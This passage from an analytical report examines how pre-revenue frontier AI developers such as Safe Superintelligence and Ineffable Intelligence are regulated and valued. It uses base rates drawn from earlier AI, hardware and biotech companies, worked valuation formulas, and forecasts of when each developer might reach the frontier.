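California has an early chance to make such a change. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the act's definitions, and has been taking public input on them. The act directs the department to consider whether "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers, a description that fits Prometheus better than the revenue test does. The department must also consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. A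 test based on money raised would meet both criteria fairly well, despite the errors in press reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

A panel that advised California's governor went further in November 2026, recommending baseline standards for "all AI companies" and independent testing both during training and after release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That would matter to Discovery Loop and Recursive Superintelligence, whose research plans depend on such automation. These are proposals for the legislature,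 and a bill could still add a revenue test. Tam's *United States* notes that bipartisan proposals in Congress for mandatory audits and incident reports have not become law either.

### When the government is also an investor

The UK's Sovereign AI fund, a public fund that invests in British AI companies, is among the backers of Ineffable Intelligence, so the government gains if the company's value rises. At the last known valuation of $5.1 billion, each 1 per cent of Ineffable would be worth $51 million on paper. Ministers also decide which safety duties to propose for developers like Ineffable. The company would be exempt if those duties applied only above a revenue threshold, but it might be covered if the threshold were based on compute.

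The same government department oversees both the fund and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Other developers and the public would therefore have reason to doubt a decision in Ineffable's favour, though this overlap does not show that anyone has treated the company leniently. A public shareholder could also use its position to ask for better safety practices. The CMA is more independent, but ministers appoint its chair and replaced him in January 2025 while pressing regulators to do more for economic growth.

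Albania's $10 million investment in Thinking Machines raises less of a conflict because Albania has little power over a company in San Francisco. Companies House, the UK's public company register, should show how many Ineffable shares the fund holds. The shareholders' agreement, which is normally private, would show whether the fund has a board seat or a veto over a sale. If it has a veto, the government, as a shareholder, could block a sale to Nvidia or Google even if the CMA found no harm to competition.

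## Comparing with earlier companies that raised money before revenue

There is some basis for comparing Safe Superintelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic or Quibi, because all four companies had well-known founders and raised very large sums before they had material revenue. The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic would lead someone to expect Safe Superintelligence to become one of the most valuable companies in the world, while the comparison with Quibi, a video service that raised $1.75 billion and closed in the year it launched, would lead them to expect investors to lose most of their money.

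A base rate is the share of similar past cases that ended in a particular way. It gives an analyst a starting estimate to adjust for whatever is unusual about the company. The rate depends heavily on which cases count as similar and what counts as success.

### Choosing the comparison group

The safest method is to choose the comparison group before looking at how its companies fared. The criteria should use only facts that investors could have known when they invested, such as the founders' records, the sum raised and the lack of revenue. "Laboratories that discovered a better training method" is not a usable group, because nobody could have listed its members in advance. The group must include every company that meets the criteria, even forgotten ones.

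Narrow comparison groups resemble the company more closely but contain few cases. Only a handful of AI laboratories have raised large sums before earning revenue and reached a known outcome. Hundreds of biotechnology companies have done so, but a successful drug company gets a patent that bars rivals from copying its product for years, while an AI developer usually has no such protection.

The definition of success should depend on the decision being made. An investor wants to know how much money came back, while a competition official wants to know whether the company survived as an independent competitor. Character.AI, a chatbot company whose founders moved to Google in 2024, succeeded for its investors but failed as an independent competitor.

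### Nine earlier companies

The table lists nine companies that raised money mainly because of their founders and plans. "Material revenue" means $100 million in a year from outside customers, and years are counted from each company's founding. DeepMind's funding rounds come from *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), a post on the blog Startup-Book that reconstructed them from company filings. The totals for Inflection, Magic Leap and Quibi come from Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns*. Most of the other figures come from company announcements and press reports of the time.

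| Company | First large round | Money raised | Years to material revenue | Outcome | Investors' return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | £15 million (2011–12) | £42 million | Never as an independent company | Google bought it in 2014 for about £400 million | Not public; the price was 9.5 times the money raised |
| OpenAI | $1 billion from Microsoft (2019) | About $1.1 billion by 2019 | 8 | Launched ChatGPT in 2022 | About 10 times for Microsoft, on paper, by October 2025 |
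| Anthropic | $124 million (2021) | About $700 million by April 2022 | 3 | Listed in November 2026 | 2.7 times for FTX, which sold in 2024 |
| Inflection | $225 million (2022) | $1.5 billion | Never | Microsoft hired most of the team in 2024 | Reportedly 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Adept | $350 million (2023) | About $415 million | Never | Amazon hired most of the team in 2024 | Reportedly about 1 times |
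| Character.AI | $150 million (2023) | About $190 million | Not before its deal | Google hired the founders in 2024 | Reportedly 2.5 times for the 2023 investors |
| Magic Leap | $542 million (2014) | $3.5 billion | Not known to have reached it | Its headset sold poorly | Not public, probably a large loss |
| Quibi | $1 billion (2018) | $1.75 billion | Never | Closed in 2020 | Reportedly about 0.2 times |
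| Argo AI | $1 billion from Ford, over five years (2017) | About $3.6 billion, including a business unit worth $1.6 billion | Never | Closed in 2022 | Ford wrote off $2.7 billion |

### What the successful AI developers had shown

DeepMind's first investors had little to judge beyond its founders and their plan. Google could also judge a working program, which DeepMind described in a paper in December 2013, a month before the purchase. The program had learned to play several Atari video games using only the picture on the screen and the score. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, held 4,490,487 of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares (27 per cent) at the sale, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. If every share sold for the same price, the fund received about £110 million. The amount it had invested is not public.

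The sale ended the investors' risk, but DeepMind then became far more expensive to run. It lost £477 million in 2019, eleven times the total it had raised before the sale, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year, according to City AM's *Google owned AI firm DeepMind turns profit for first time*. Its turnover rose from £266 million in 2019 to £826 million in 2020, and DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) gives £1,365 million for 2021 and £1,081 million for 2022. All of this turnover came from other companies in the Google group, which paid DeepMind for research.

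An unnamed source quoted by Hellard in *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* said that the amount Alphabet pays for internal services "can be entirely arbitrary". DeepMind's profit of £43.8 million in 2020 therefore does not show whether outsiders would have paid for its work. DeepMind went on to produce AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and now leads work on Google's Gemini models. Its history shows that a laboratory without customers can be very valuable to a wealthy owner, but not that DeepMind could have survived alone.

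OpenAI began in December 2015 with $1 billion of pledges but received only a small part of that. It said in 2024 that Elon Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI had no product, but it had published research that outsiders could judge. Its GPT-2 model could write several coherent paragraphs, and another system had beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2. In 2020 it began selling developers access to GPT-3, so it had some income before ChatGPT. By October 2025 Microsoft had committed a total of $13 billion to OpenAI and held about 27 per cent of the company, a stake worth some $135 billion.

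Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI and helped to establish how language models improve with more compute, so the investors who put in $124 million in 2021 were backing people who had already made the central method work. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, the year it released Claude, then $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*. Its operating losses over those three years totalled $11.6 billion, more than sixteen times what it had raised by April 2022. Even a developer that finds customers quickly may need many more funding rounds, each of which dilutes the early investors.

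The return on Anthropic's early shares depended on when their owner sold. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid about $500 million for its stake. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake, then just under 8 per cent of the company, for about $1.3 billion in 2024. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If later funding rounds had halved FTX's share, it would have been worth about $59 billion at the listing, nearly 120 times what FTX paid.

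The $2 trillion valuation in many headlines is based on the opening price of $111.50 a share, which *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares closed that day at just over $97. That price implies a valuation of about $1.75 trillion.

Safe Superintelligence raised a billion dollars within four months of its founding, sooner than any of the three successes. DeepMind never raised that much as an independent company, OpenAI received its first billion in its fourth year, and Anthropic reached that total about two years after its founding, around the time it released Claude. Investors in the newest developers are putting in more money than investors in these three did, and have less evidence to go on.

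### How a licence-and-hire deal pays investors

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all ended their independent research on leading models through licence-and-hire deals. Such a deal usually has four steps:

1. The larger firm offers jobs to the founders and the staff it wants, and pays them in salary and its own shares.
2. It pays the start-up a fee to use its technology, usually without demanding exclusive rights. It may pay a further sum for a promise that the start-up won't sue over the hiring.
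3. The start-up adds the fee to its unspent cash, sets aside money for debts, taxes and future costs, and pays the rest to its shareholders as a dividend or by buying back their shares.
4. The start-up continues under new managers with the remaining staff, its own copy of the technology and whatever cash it kept.

Investors' liquidation preference may not apply at the third step. A company's certificate of incorporation often treats a merger or an exclusive licence of its main technology as a sale, which triggers the preference, but a non-exclusive licence may not count as one. In that case, the board and the investors have to negotiate how to divide the money.

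Suppose a start-up has raised $1 billion and spent $600 million. A larger firm pays it $700 million, and the company keeps $100 million to continue operating. It can return $1 billion to investors, exactly what they put in:

$400 million of unspent cash + $700 million fee − $100 million kept = $1 billion

If it had raised $5 billion and spent $3 billion, the same fee would leave $2.6 billion for investors, or 52 per cent of their money.

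Microsoft's payment alone could not have covered the returns reported for Inflection's investors. ARPU's *Generative AI Funding Soars to Record $56 Billion in 2024* reports that Microsoft paid about $650 million. Press reports said that investors in Inflection's first round would get back 1.5 times their money and those in the second 1.1 times. On rounds of $225 million and $1.3 billion, that comes to nearly $1.8 billion, which leaves about $1.1 billion to come from elsewhere. Inflection is unlikely to have had that much cash left, because it had been building a large cluster of chips. More likely, part of the second round was cloud credit, as press reports said when it closed, and the reported multiples apply only to cash. Without the payment records, the 1.1 multiple can't be treated as a return on the whole $1.5 billion raised.

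Amazon reportedly paid about $330 million in the Adept deal, four fifths of what Adept had raised, and investors roughly recovered their money. Character.AI's investors did much better, because the company had raised only about $190 million and Google paid $2.7 billion. Google wanted Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer.

What remained of each company also differed. Inflection moved from its consumer chatbot to business software, and Adept continued with a small team. Character.AI kept most of its staff and its popular chat service but stopped trying to build its own leading models. Merger law may not stop such a deal, for the reasons given in the authorities' findings on Inflection (see the previous section).

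The price seems to depend mostly on how much the buyer wants particular people, and little on how much the start-up has spent. Investors did well when the companies had raised a few hundred million dollars, but a fee as large as Google's would cover only about a third of the $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence may have raised. AMD's $8.2 billion agreement to buy World Labs and Nvidia's reported $20 billion deal with Groq were larger, although Groq already had products and customers.

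These deals also distort statistics on how start-ups end. ARPU values generative AI mergers and acquisitions in 2024 at $951 million, excluding the Inflection and Character.AI deals. Those two deals were together worth three and a half times as much. An analyst who looks only for acquisitions and bankruptcies would count both companies as still independent.

### The best-funded companies of early 2024

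S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) avoids some of the problems of a list drawn up from memory. In early 2024 S&P Global identified 14 leading generative AI start-ups, most of them model developers, and in February 2026 it checked what had happened to them. Three of the ten best funded entering 2024 had gone bankrupt, lost their teams to larger firms or otherwise shrunk to a fraction of their former size. Measured by growth in valuation, nine of the 14 had stalled.

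That leaves five of 14, or 36 per cent, that kept growing, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. S&P Global warns that a stalled valuation does not mean failure, and most of the stalled companies were still operating. The group also includes companies that already had customers, which should make its results better than those of a group without revenue. But two years is a short time, and some of the nine stalled companies may recover.

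Investors funded newcomers instead. S&P Global names World Labs, the search company Perplexity and Elon Musk's xAI among those that overtook the earlier leaders. *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026) reports that SpaceX has since bought xAI for $250 billion. That price could make xAI a great success for investors who backed it before it had much revenue, but it is weaker evidence of xAI's value than an unrelated buyer's offer would be, because Musk controlled both companies.

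### Magic Leap, Quibi and Argo AI

Of the three companies that are not laboratories, Magic Leap is the closest to a pre-revenue AI developer. It worked for years on a headset that adds computer images to the wearer's view, showing it privately to investors and keeping the details secret. The headset went on sale in 2018 for $2,295, and few people bought it. The private demonstrations had persuaded expert investors, including Google, that the technology was promising, but had revealed little about whether it would work as an affordable product. Nvidia's private look at Safe Superintelligence's research is limited in the same way.

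Argo AI had better technical evidence. By 2022 it was running some cars without drivers in Miami and Austin. But Ford decided that profitable self-driving cars were still a long way off and stopped investing. Volkswagen, the other main backer, also stopped, and the two carmakers offered jobs to many of the staff. Argo had depended on these two companies for money and access to customers, so it closed soon after.

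Quibi is a much less useful comparison because it made short videos for phones and had no difficult scientific problem to solve. It is relevant only to the question of whether famous founders make a good investment, which is how Etzioni uses it. An analyst comparing research companies could reasonably leave it out.

### What happened to 319 biotechnology companies

Etzioni considers biotechnology the closest parallel. He cites a Bentley University study as showing more than $100 billion in "net shareholder value" despite a failure rate above 50 per cent, though the study's results are more complicated than that.

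Cleary, McNamee and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing long-term value creation after biotech and non-biotech IPOs, 1997–2016*, identified 319 companies that were developing treatments and had listed on Nasdaq between 1997 and 2016. They paired each with a company from another industry that had listed at almost the same time, typically within two days, so that both faced the same market conditions. They followed all the companies to the end of 2016. The dollar figures are adjusted for inflation.

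| | Biotech | Paired companies |
|---|---|---|
| Final market value below first-day value | 54% | 55% |
| Bankrupt or liquidated | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Acquired | 29.5% | 28.5% |
| Total rise in shareholder value | $132 billion | $169 billion |
| Final market value below net capital raised | 60% | 42% |
| Total net value created | $93 billion | $411 billion |

The "failure rate" is the 54 per cent of companies whose market value ended below its level on the first day of trading. Very few of them went bankrupt. Shareholder value is a company's final market value plus the dividends and share buybacks it paid. Net value created is the final market value minus the capital the company had raised since its founding, net of dividends and buybacks. Etzioni's figure matches shareholder value, although the word "net" suggests net value created, which was below $100 billion.

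Even the $132 billion overstates what investors gained after the first day. The biotech companies sold another $101 billion of shares after listing, and that money also adds to a company's market value. The totals in the study allow a rough correction:

$254 billion final shareholder value − $122 billion first-day value − $101 billion of new shares = $31 billion

Public investors as a group thus gained about $31 billion on $223 billion of shares. The other net value, about $62 billion, already existed at the end of the first day, when it belonged mainly to founders and private investors. This calculation ignores when each sum arrived, so it doesn't give a yearly return. It suggests that biotech investors who bought early and privately did well, and that most of the later growth came from new money.

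Cleary and colleagues conclude that biotech companies were no riskier after listing than other young companies. That is encouraging for AI developers, but the study covers companies only from the time they list, so it leaves out every biotech start-up that failed before then. It also excludes the industry's early successes, such as Genentech and Amgen. Of the 414 companies across the two groups that were still active at the end of 2016, 274 had listed in 2013 or later, too recently to show a long-term outcome.

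The average also hides a large difference between companies with new science and those with proven methods. McNamee and Ledley (2013), in *Translational Science by Public Biotechnology Companies in the IPO “Class of 2000”*, followed 46 biotech companies that listed around the peak of the dot-com boom. They sorted them by the maturity of their main technology when they listed:

| Technology at listing | Companies | Approved products by 2010 | Average final value compared with value at listing |
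|---|---|---|---|
| New, such as genomics | 18 | 0 | 0.7 times |
| Growing or established | 28 | 17 | 1.2 times |

The 18 companies with the newest science had the highest valuations when they listed, averaging eight times the capital they had raised. Ten years later, none was still focused on advancing its original technology. Five were testing products that had come from it, five had switched to older technologies or products licensed from others, and five had dropped it in a merger or acquisition. Two had gone bankrupt, and a drug company had turned the last one into a research centre.

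Safe Superintelligence, Flapping Airplanes and Ineffable Intelligence resemble the companies in the first row because they depend on methods nobody has yet made work at scale. Reflection, which uses known methods, is closer to those in the second. But 18 companies from one boom are weak evidence. Many of them worked on genomics, and McNamee and Ledley accept that the problem may have been specific to that field. Even so, these companies lost less value than the Nasdaq index, which fell by almost half over the decade.

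Biotech companies have several drugs to try and well-defined tests for each to pass. Cleary and colleagues put the chance that a listed company would contribute to at least one approved product at 52 per cent, even though about 90 per cent of individual drug candidates fail. An AI laboratory that relies on a single training method lacks the protection of having several candidates.

### The base rate under two groupings

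The first grouping contains the six AI developers in the table of nine companies. The second adds Magic Leap, Quibi and Argo AI.

| Definition of success | Six AI developers | All nine companies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent company with material revenue | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Investors received more than they paid, in cash or on paper | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |

The base rate ranges from 22 to 83 per cent, even though every figure is based on the same facts about the companies. The second row counts DeepMind as profitable because of its sale price and relies on the press reports about Inflection being correct. If Inflection's investors as a whole lost money, the rates in that row fall to 67 and 44 per cent.

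The small number of companies adds more uncertainty. Even if the nine were a random sample of similar companies, two successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 3 to 60 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The list of earlier companies contains the ones people remember, so it isn't a random sample. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that survived or became famous. Suppose investors backed 40 laboratories and two succeeded, a true success rate of 5 per cent. If an analyst remembers both successes but only seven of the 38 failures, the rate appears to be two in nine, or 22 per cent. Including some failures, such as Quibi and Magic Leap, doesn't remove the bias, because people remember those companies for the size of their losses and forget a laboratory that spent $30 million and closed quietly.

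Starting from a list made before the outcomes were known, as S&P Global did, avoids this problem. An analyst with access to a venture database could list every AI research company that had raised at least $50 million without material revenue by the end of 2022, then use company registers and staff careers to trace what happened to each one. That search would also find licence-and-hire deals that the database doesn't record as exits.

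A reasonable starting estimate is that any one of today's best-funded developers has a 10 to 35 per cent chance of becoming an independent company with material revenue, defined here as $100 million a year. That is a very low bar for a company valued at $40 billion. The range is a judgement. The top is close to S&P Global's five in 14, which is generous because that group included companies with customers. The bottom allows for failed companies that have been forgotten.

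### Whether rivals' revenue changes the odds

Defenders of the new developers can object that all these comparisons are out of date, because a developer that finds a better method today would enter a market that already exists. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, nobody knew whether customers would pay for a general language model. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Moran.

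This argument is strong against the comparison with Argo AI, because Argo had no proven market, but weaker against the comparison with Quibi. Netflix had about $20 billion in revenue in 2019, the year before Quibi launched, so people were willing to pay for video but did not want Quibi's.

A simple calculation separates the parts of the argument. Independent success requires that the method works, that customers want the result, and that the company keeps enough of its lead to profit:

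chance of success = chance the method works × chance customers pay × chance the company keeps its lead

Suppose the three chances for a laboratory in 2019 were 30, 40 and 50 per cent. Multiplied together, they give a 6 per cent chance of success. Rivals' revenue might raise the second to 95 per cent today, which would more than double the chance of success, to 14 per cent, if nothing else changed. But that revenue also pays for competitors who can copy a good idea. If this reduced the third to 20 per cent, the chance of success would be 5.7 per cent, slightly lower than in 2019. These inputs are invented, but they show that the argument depends on whether a newcomer can keep its advantage.

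Anthropic's history supports the optimists, because it released Claude after ChatGPT had become a worldwide success and still built a business worth more than a trillion dollars. But its resources now make a similar challenge harder. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Financial Express, more than three times what the ten pre-revenue developers have raised in total. A newcomer also has less time to benefit from a lead, because the top model now changes every few months. Safe Superintelligence can slow imitation by keeping its research secret, but staff who leave take some of that knowledge with them.

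Rich rivals improve the outcome for investors when a developer fails. The firms that paid for Inflection's, Adept's and Character.AI's staff in 2024 now face more competitors, with more money, for the same people. A failed developer with a respected team may therefore fetch more than it would have then, provided it seeks a buyer before its best researchers leave.

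## Working out what a price implies about timelines and returns

A valuation reflects how likely an investor thinks a developer is to succeed, how much success would be worth, and how long it would take. Working backwards from the price shows which combinations of these estimates would justify it. Many combinations would, so a high price alone doesn't show that investors expect advanced AI soon.

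### From a price to a probability

Consider an investor who buys shares in a developer that will either succeed after a certain number of years or become worthless. The most the investor should pay is:

price today = probability of success × value at success × share kept ÷ (1 + required return)^years

The share kept is the part of the investor's original percentage that survives dilution. Three later rounds that each sold 16 per cent of the company would leave 59 per cent of it (0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84). The required return is the yearly return an investor demands for bearing an investment's risk. Someone who requires 20 per cent will pay $1 now for an average of $1.20 next year, or of $2.49 in five years. Rearranging the terms gives the probability that would justify a given price:

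probability = price today × (1 + required return)^years ÷ (value at success × share kept)

Safe Superintelligence's last known valuation, $32 billion, comes from a $2 billion round in April 2025, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. If the investors require 20 per cent a year and keep 60 per cent of their share, an outcome of $1 trillion after five years needs this probability:

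$32 billion × 1.2⁵ ÷ ($1,000 billion × 0.6) = $79.6 billion ÷ $600 billion = 13 per cent

If the same outcome takes ten years, the price has to grow 6.2-fold instead of 2.5-fold, and the probability rises to 33 per cent.

| Value at success | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 44% | Impossible | Impossible |
| $1 trillion | 13% | 33% | 82% |
| $3 trillion | 4% | 11% | 27% |
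| $10 trillion | 1.3% | 3.3% | 8.2% |

If investors require a 20 per cent annual return, a 13 per cent chance that a company will be worth $1 trillion in five years justifies about the same price today as an 11 per cent chance that it will be worth $3 trillion in ten. The price alone therefore can't show whether investors think success will come soon, is likely or would be enormous. At the same required return, doubling either the probability of success or the company's value if it succeeds lets an investor pay the same price and wait another 3.8 years.

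The price does rule out some beliefs. To justify it, even certain success would have to be worth at least $330 billion if it took ten years, and about $820 billion if it took fifteen. A 33 per cent chance of $1 trillion also looks optimistic, since the previous section estimated a 10 to 35 per cent chance of reaching just $100 million in yearly revenue.

### The return investors require

The result is sensitive to the assumed 20 per cent required return. The necessary probability of reaching $1 trillion in ten years is 14 per cent if investors require 10 per cent a year and 74 per cent if they require 30 per cent. An outsider who guesses the required return wrongly could misjudge investors' confidence by a factor of five, even without making any mistake about AI.

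Oren Etzioni writes in GeekWire that early-stage venture investors aim for a tenfold return on their money, which is 26 per cent a year over ten years or 58 per cent over five. They hope to earn this on a company that succeeds, whereas the 20 per cent above is an average across successes and failures. Putting 58 per cent into the formula would count the risk of failure twice, once in the probability and again in the return.

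Etzioni applies the tenfold target to his twelve companies without revenue. Their combined valuation is $127 billion, so they would have to become worth about $1.3 trillion. He expects most of them to return nothing, so a single winner would have to supply almost all of that value. The assumptions used for Safe Superintelligence give a similar multiple. Investors who require 20 per cent a year for ten years need 6.2 times their money, and if they keep 60 per cent of their original stake, the company has to become 10.3 times as valuable.

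Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, so a winner of that size is possible. But Etzioni's calculation assumes that one of the twelve companies will get that big. If there is only a 50% chance that one does, the winner has to be worth about $2.5 trillion. The calculation also assumes that an investor owns the same fraction of all twelve, which few do. Project Prometheus, valued at $38 billion in his table, would have to grow 33-fold to be the winner, and AMI Labs, at $3.5 billion, more than 360-fold. An investor who owns only Safe Superintelligence would gain nothing if either did.

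### Evidence that narrows the range

Founders' timelines are the most direct evidence for the number of years. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was about five to 20 years away. At five years, a $1 trillion outcome would need a probability of about 15 per cent. At 20 years, success would have to be worth $2.3 trillion even if it were certain. His estimate was for when the technology would exist, though, and another company might build it first.

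Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take years, if not a decade. Three months later he said today's language models would be useful for three to five years. David Silver of Ineffable Intelligence is not known to have given a date, though FutureSearch recounts that he calls human data a fossil fuel and wants systems to learn from their own experience. Founders also have an interest in what they predict, because a near date helps them justify a high price and a distant one gives them an excuse for having no product.

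Revenue projections would show when a developer expects revenue and how much. No projection that these developers gave their investors is public, and The Information concluded in early 2025 that investors must be considering more than projections of "currently nonexistent revenue". An analyst can instead calculate how much revenue a developer would need to justify a given valuation if it succeeds. Anthropic listed at about 34 times its annualised revenue for the first nine months of 2026. At that multiple, a $1 trillion company would need about $30 billion of revenue a year. At ten times revenue, which is more typical of a company whose growth has slowed, it would need $100 billion.

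The length of a compute contract is informative only if the developer can't leave early. Reflection's lease with SpaceX runs to the end of 2029 but can be ended with three months' notice, so it shows little about what Reflection expects in 2029. Safe Superintelligence's plan to increase its compute tenfold within a year is better evidence about timing. According to FutureSearch, Sutskever justified the Nvidia deal by saying the company has "research that is worthy of scaling up". That suggests he has a particular large experiment in mind, though such an experiment may be many years from a product.

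Venture funds usually last ten years, with possible short extensions, and make most of their new investments in the first few years. A fund that bought Safe Superintelligence shares in its third year would have about seven years to sell them. To justify the price, a $1 trillion outcome within those seven years would need a probability of 19 per cent. But the fund could meet its deadline by selling the shares long before any superintelligence exists, or by handing them to its own investors. In 2021 Sequoia Capital, one of the company's backers, moved to a main fund with no end date, and Nvidia, Alphabet and Bezos have no such deadline.

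Paying in stages would mean investors expect to learn something before they have paid everything. Suppose Safe Superintelligence's investors had paid half at once and owed the rest after two years only if the company passed a technical test, which it had a 40 per cent chance of doing. They would then need the company to have an overall chance of about 8.5 per cent, instead of 13 per cent, of reaching $1 trillion in five years, because most failures would cost them only half the money. The date of the test would also show when they expected the first real evidence. No such schedules are public for any of these companies, and whether investors commonly use them is disputed.

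Outsiders may have to wait a long time for better evidence. FutureSearch gives a 42 per cent chance that Safe Superintelligence will have shown the public nothing, not even a research paper, by the end of 2028.

### When six developers might reach the frontier

FutureSearch has forecast when each of six developers will first have a frontier model. A released model counts if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index, and an unreleased one counts if press reports and independent experts credibly place it in the same class.

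| Developer | Median date | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines Lab | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

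"Never" at the upper end means that FutureSearch sees at least a one in ten chance that the company never meets its definition of success. Even the narrowest range, Safe Superintelligence's, covers almost twelve years. The later dates partly reflect how FutureSearch measures success. AMI Labs is building models of the physical world that a ranking of language models can't measure, so it could do very well by its own standards without meeting the definition.

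Investors have to wait longer than these dates suggest, because they can't sell at the price a frontier model justifies until some time after the company develops it. Anthropic listed more than three years after releasing Claude. If Safe Superintelligence reached the frontier in April 2031 and listed three and a half years later, its 2025 investors would have waited nine and a half years. They would need a 30 per cent chance of a $1 trillion outcome.

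Using only the median date for success makes the price look harder to justify than it is. If success were equally likely to come after five years or after fifteen, the average wait would be ten years, but a $1 trillion outcome would need a probability of only 23 per cent to justify the price, compared with 33 per cent for a fixed ten-year wait. Success after five years is worth six times as much today as success after fifteen, so a wider range of dates around the same average raises the investment's expected present value.

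A distant date can also go with a low valuation. AMI Labs has the latest median date of the six, but investors valued it at only $3.5 billion in March 2026. If AMI had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in June 2039, it would have to be worth about $330 billion then, on the same assumptions about return and dilution. Safe Superintelligence would have to be worth about $800 billion by April 2031.

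### Are the backers betting against superintelligence?

FutureSearch concludes from its forecasts that people who invest in these developers "are betting against superintelligence". Its argument starts from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate AI research and have far more compute than any newcomer. If they succeed, their lead will grow with each improvement. FutureSearch expects superhuman AI around 2031, before its median date for most of the newcomers. An investor in a newcomer must therefore believe that today's language models will stop improving and that a different method will win ten or more years from now, which FutureSearch calls "a narrow space of possible futures".

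The forecasts only partly support this. FutureSearch gives Safe Superintelligence a one in ten chance of having a frontier model by November 2027 and an even chance by April 2031, the year it expects superhuman AI. A 13 per cent chance of a $1 trillion outcome in five years is enough to justify the $32 billion price. An investor who accepted FutureSearch's dates could still pay that price if they thought the company would have about a one in four chance of that outcome once it had reached the frontier by April 2031. The argument fits Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs better, because their median dates are more than five years after 2031.

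Discovery Loop is a poor fit for a different reason: its backers are betting that AI can speed up AI research. FutureSearch admits that the usual explanations for backing newcomers don't account for this company. They don't account for Recursive Superintelligence either, which FutureSearch did not include.

Backers' own statements about these companies differ. Sequoia Capital's *Safe Superintelligence* describes that company's one product as a safe superintelligence, which an investor who thought nobody would build one would be unlikely to fund. Sequoia's David Cahn has called Flapping Airplanes an AGI lab for young people, according to 24-ore's *Laboratori njëvjeçar i inteligjencës artificiale Flapping Airplanes mbledh 1 miliard dollarë*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. GV's *Better Wings* is closer to FutureSearch's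 account because it argues that true intelligence "requires new approaches, not just larger clusters", which is a bet against the incumbents' present method but not against superintelligence. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* opens with founders so impressive that "it doesn't matter what they're building", rather than with a technical thesis. These pages are partly advertisements to other founders, so they are weak evidence of what the firms privately believe.

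FutureSearch also infers too quickly what investors believe from what must happen for them to make money. An investor might see a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence by 2031 and make every newcomer worthless. That investor could still pay $32 billion for Safe Superintelligence by giving it a 26 per cent chance of reaching $1 trillion otherwise, which is a 13 per cent chance overall. FutureSearch is probably right that most of the newcomers would pay off mainly in futures where the incumbents don't win first, but that doesn't mean their investors consider those futures the most likely.

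### Reasons to pay that need no view on superintelligence

**A sale can limit investors' losses.** Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and the company refused, according to FutureSearch. Meta then hired one of its co-founders, Daniel Gross. If investors were sure to get all their money back after two years whenever the research failed, the required probability of reaching $1 trillion in ten years would fall from 33 to 13 per cent. If they were sure to get back only half, it would fall only to 24 per cent. The protection weakens as the company spends its cash.

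**A later investor may pay more.** A 48 per cent chance of selling in two years at three times the purchase price gives an expected return of 20 per cent a year, even if the shares are otherwise worthless. An investor with this plan only has to predict what other investors will pay. But the next buyer also needs a reason to pay, and selling shares in a private company is much harder than getting an increase on paper because it usually requires the company's consent.

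**A small stake can lead to a larger one.** Early investors often have the right to buy enough shares in the next round to keep their percentage, and they see results before outsiders do. The right doesn't guarantee a low price, so it is valuable mainly when the founders turn away most of the investors who want to join a round. A firm that puts $50 million into ten developers may be paying chiefly for the chance to put $500 million into the one that makes progress.

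**A stake in a newcomer can offset losses on an investor's other holdings.** Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz have stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as well as in several newcomers. An investor with $10 billion in the two incumbents might lose half of it if a new method overtook them. A $200 million stake in Safe Superintelligence, bought at the $32 billion valuation, would be worth $3.75 billion if the company reached $1 trillion, after the same dilution as before, which would cover three quarters of the loss. If the company had only a 5 per cent chance of reaching that value, the stake would lose money on average, but the investor might still want it as insurance.

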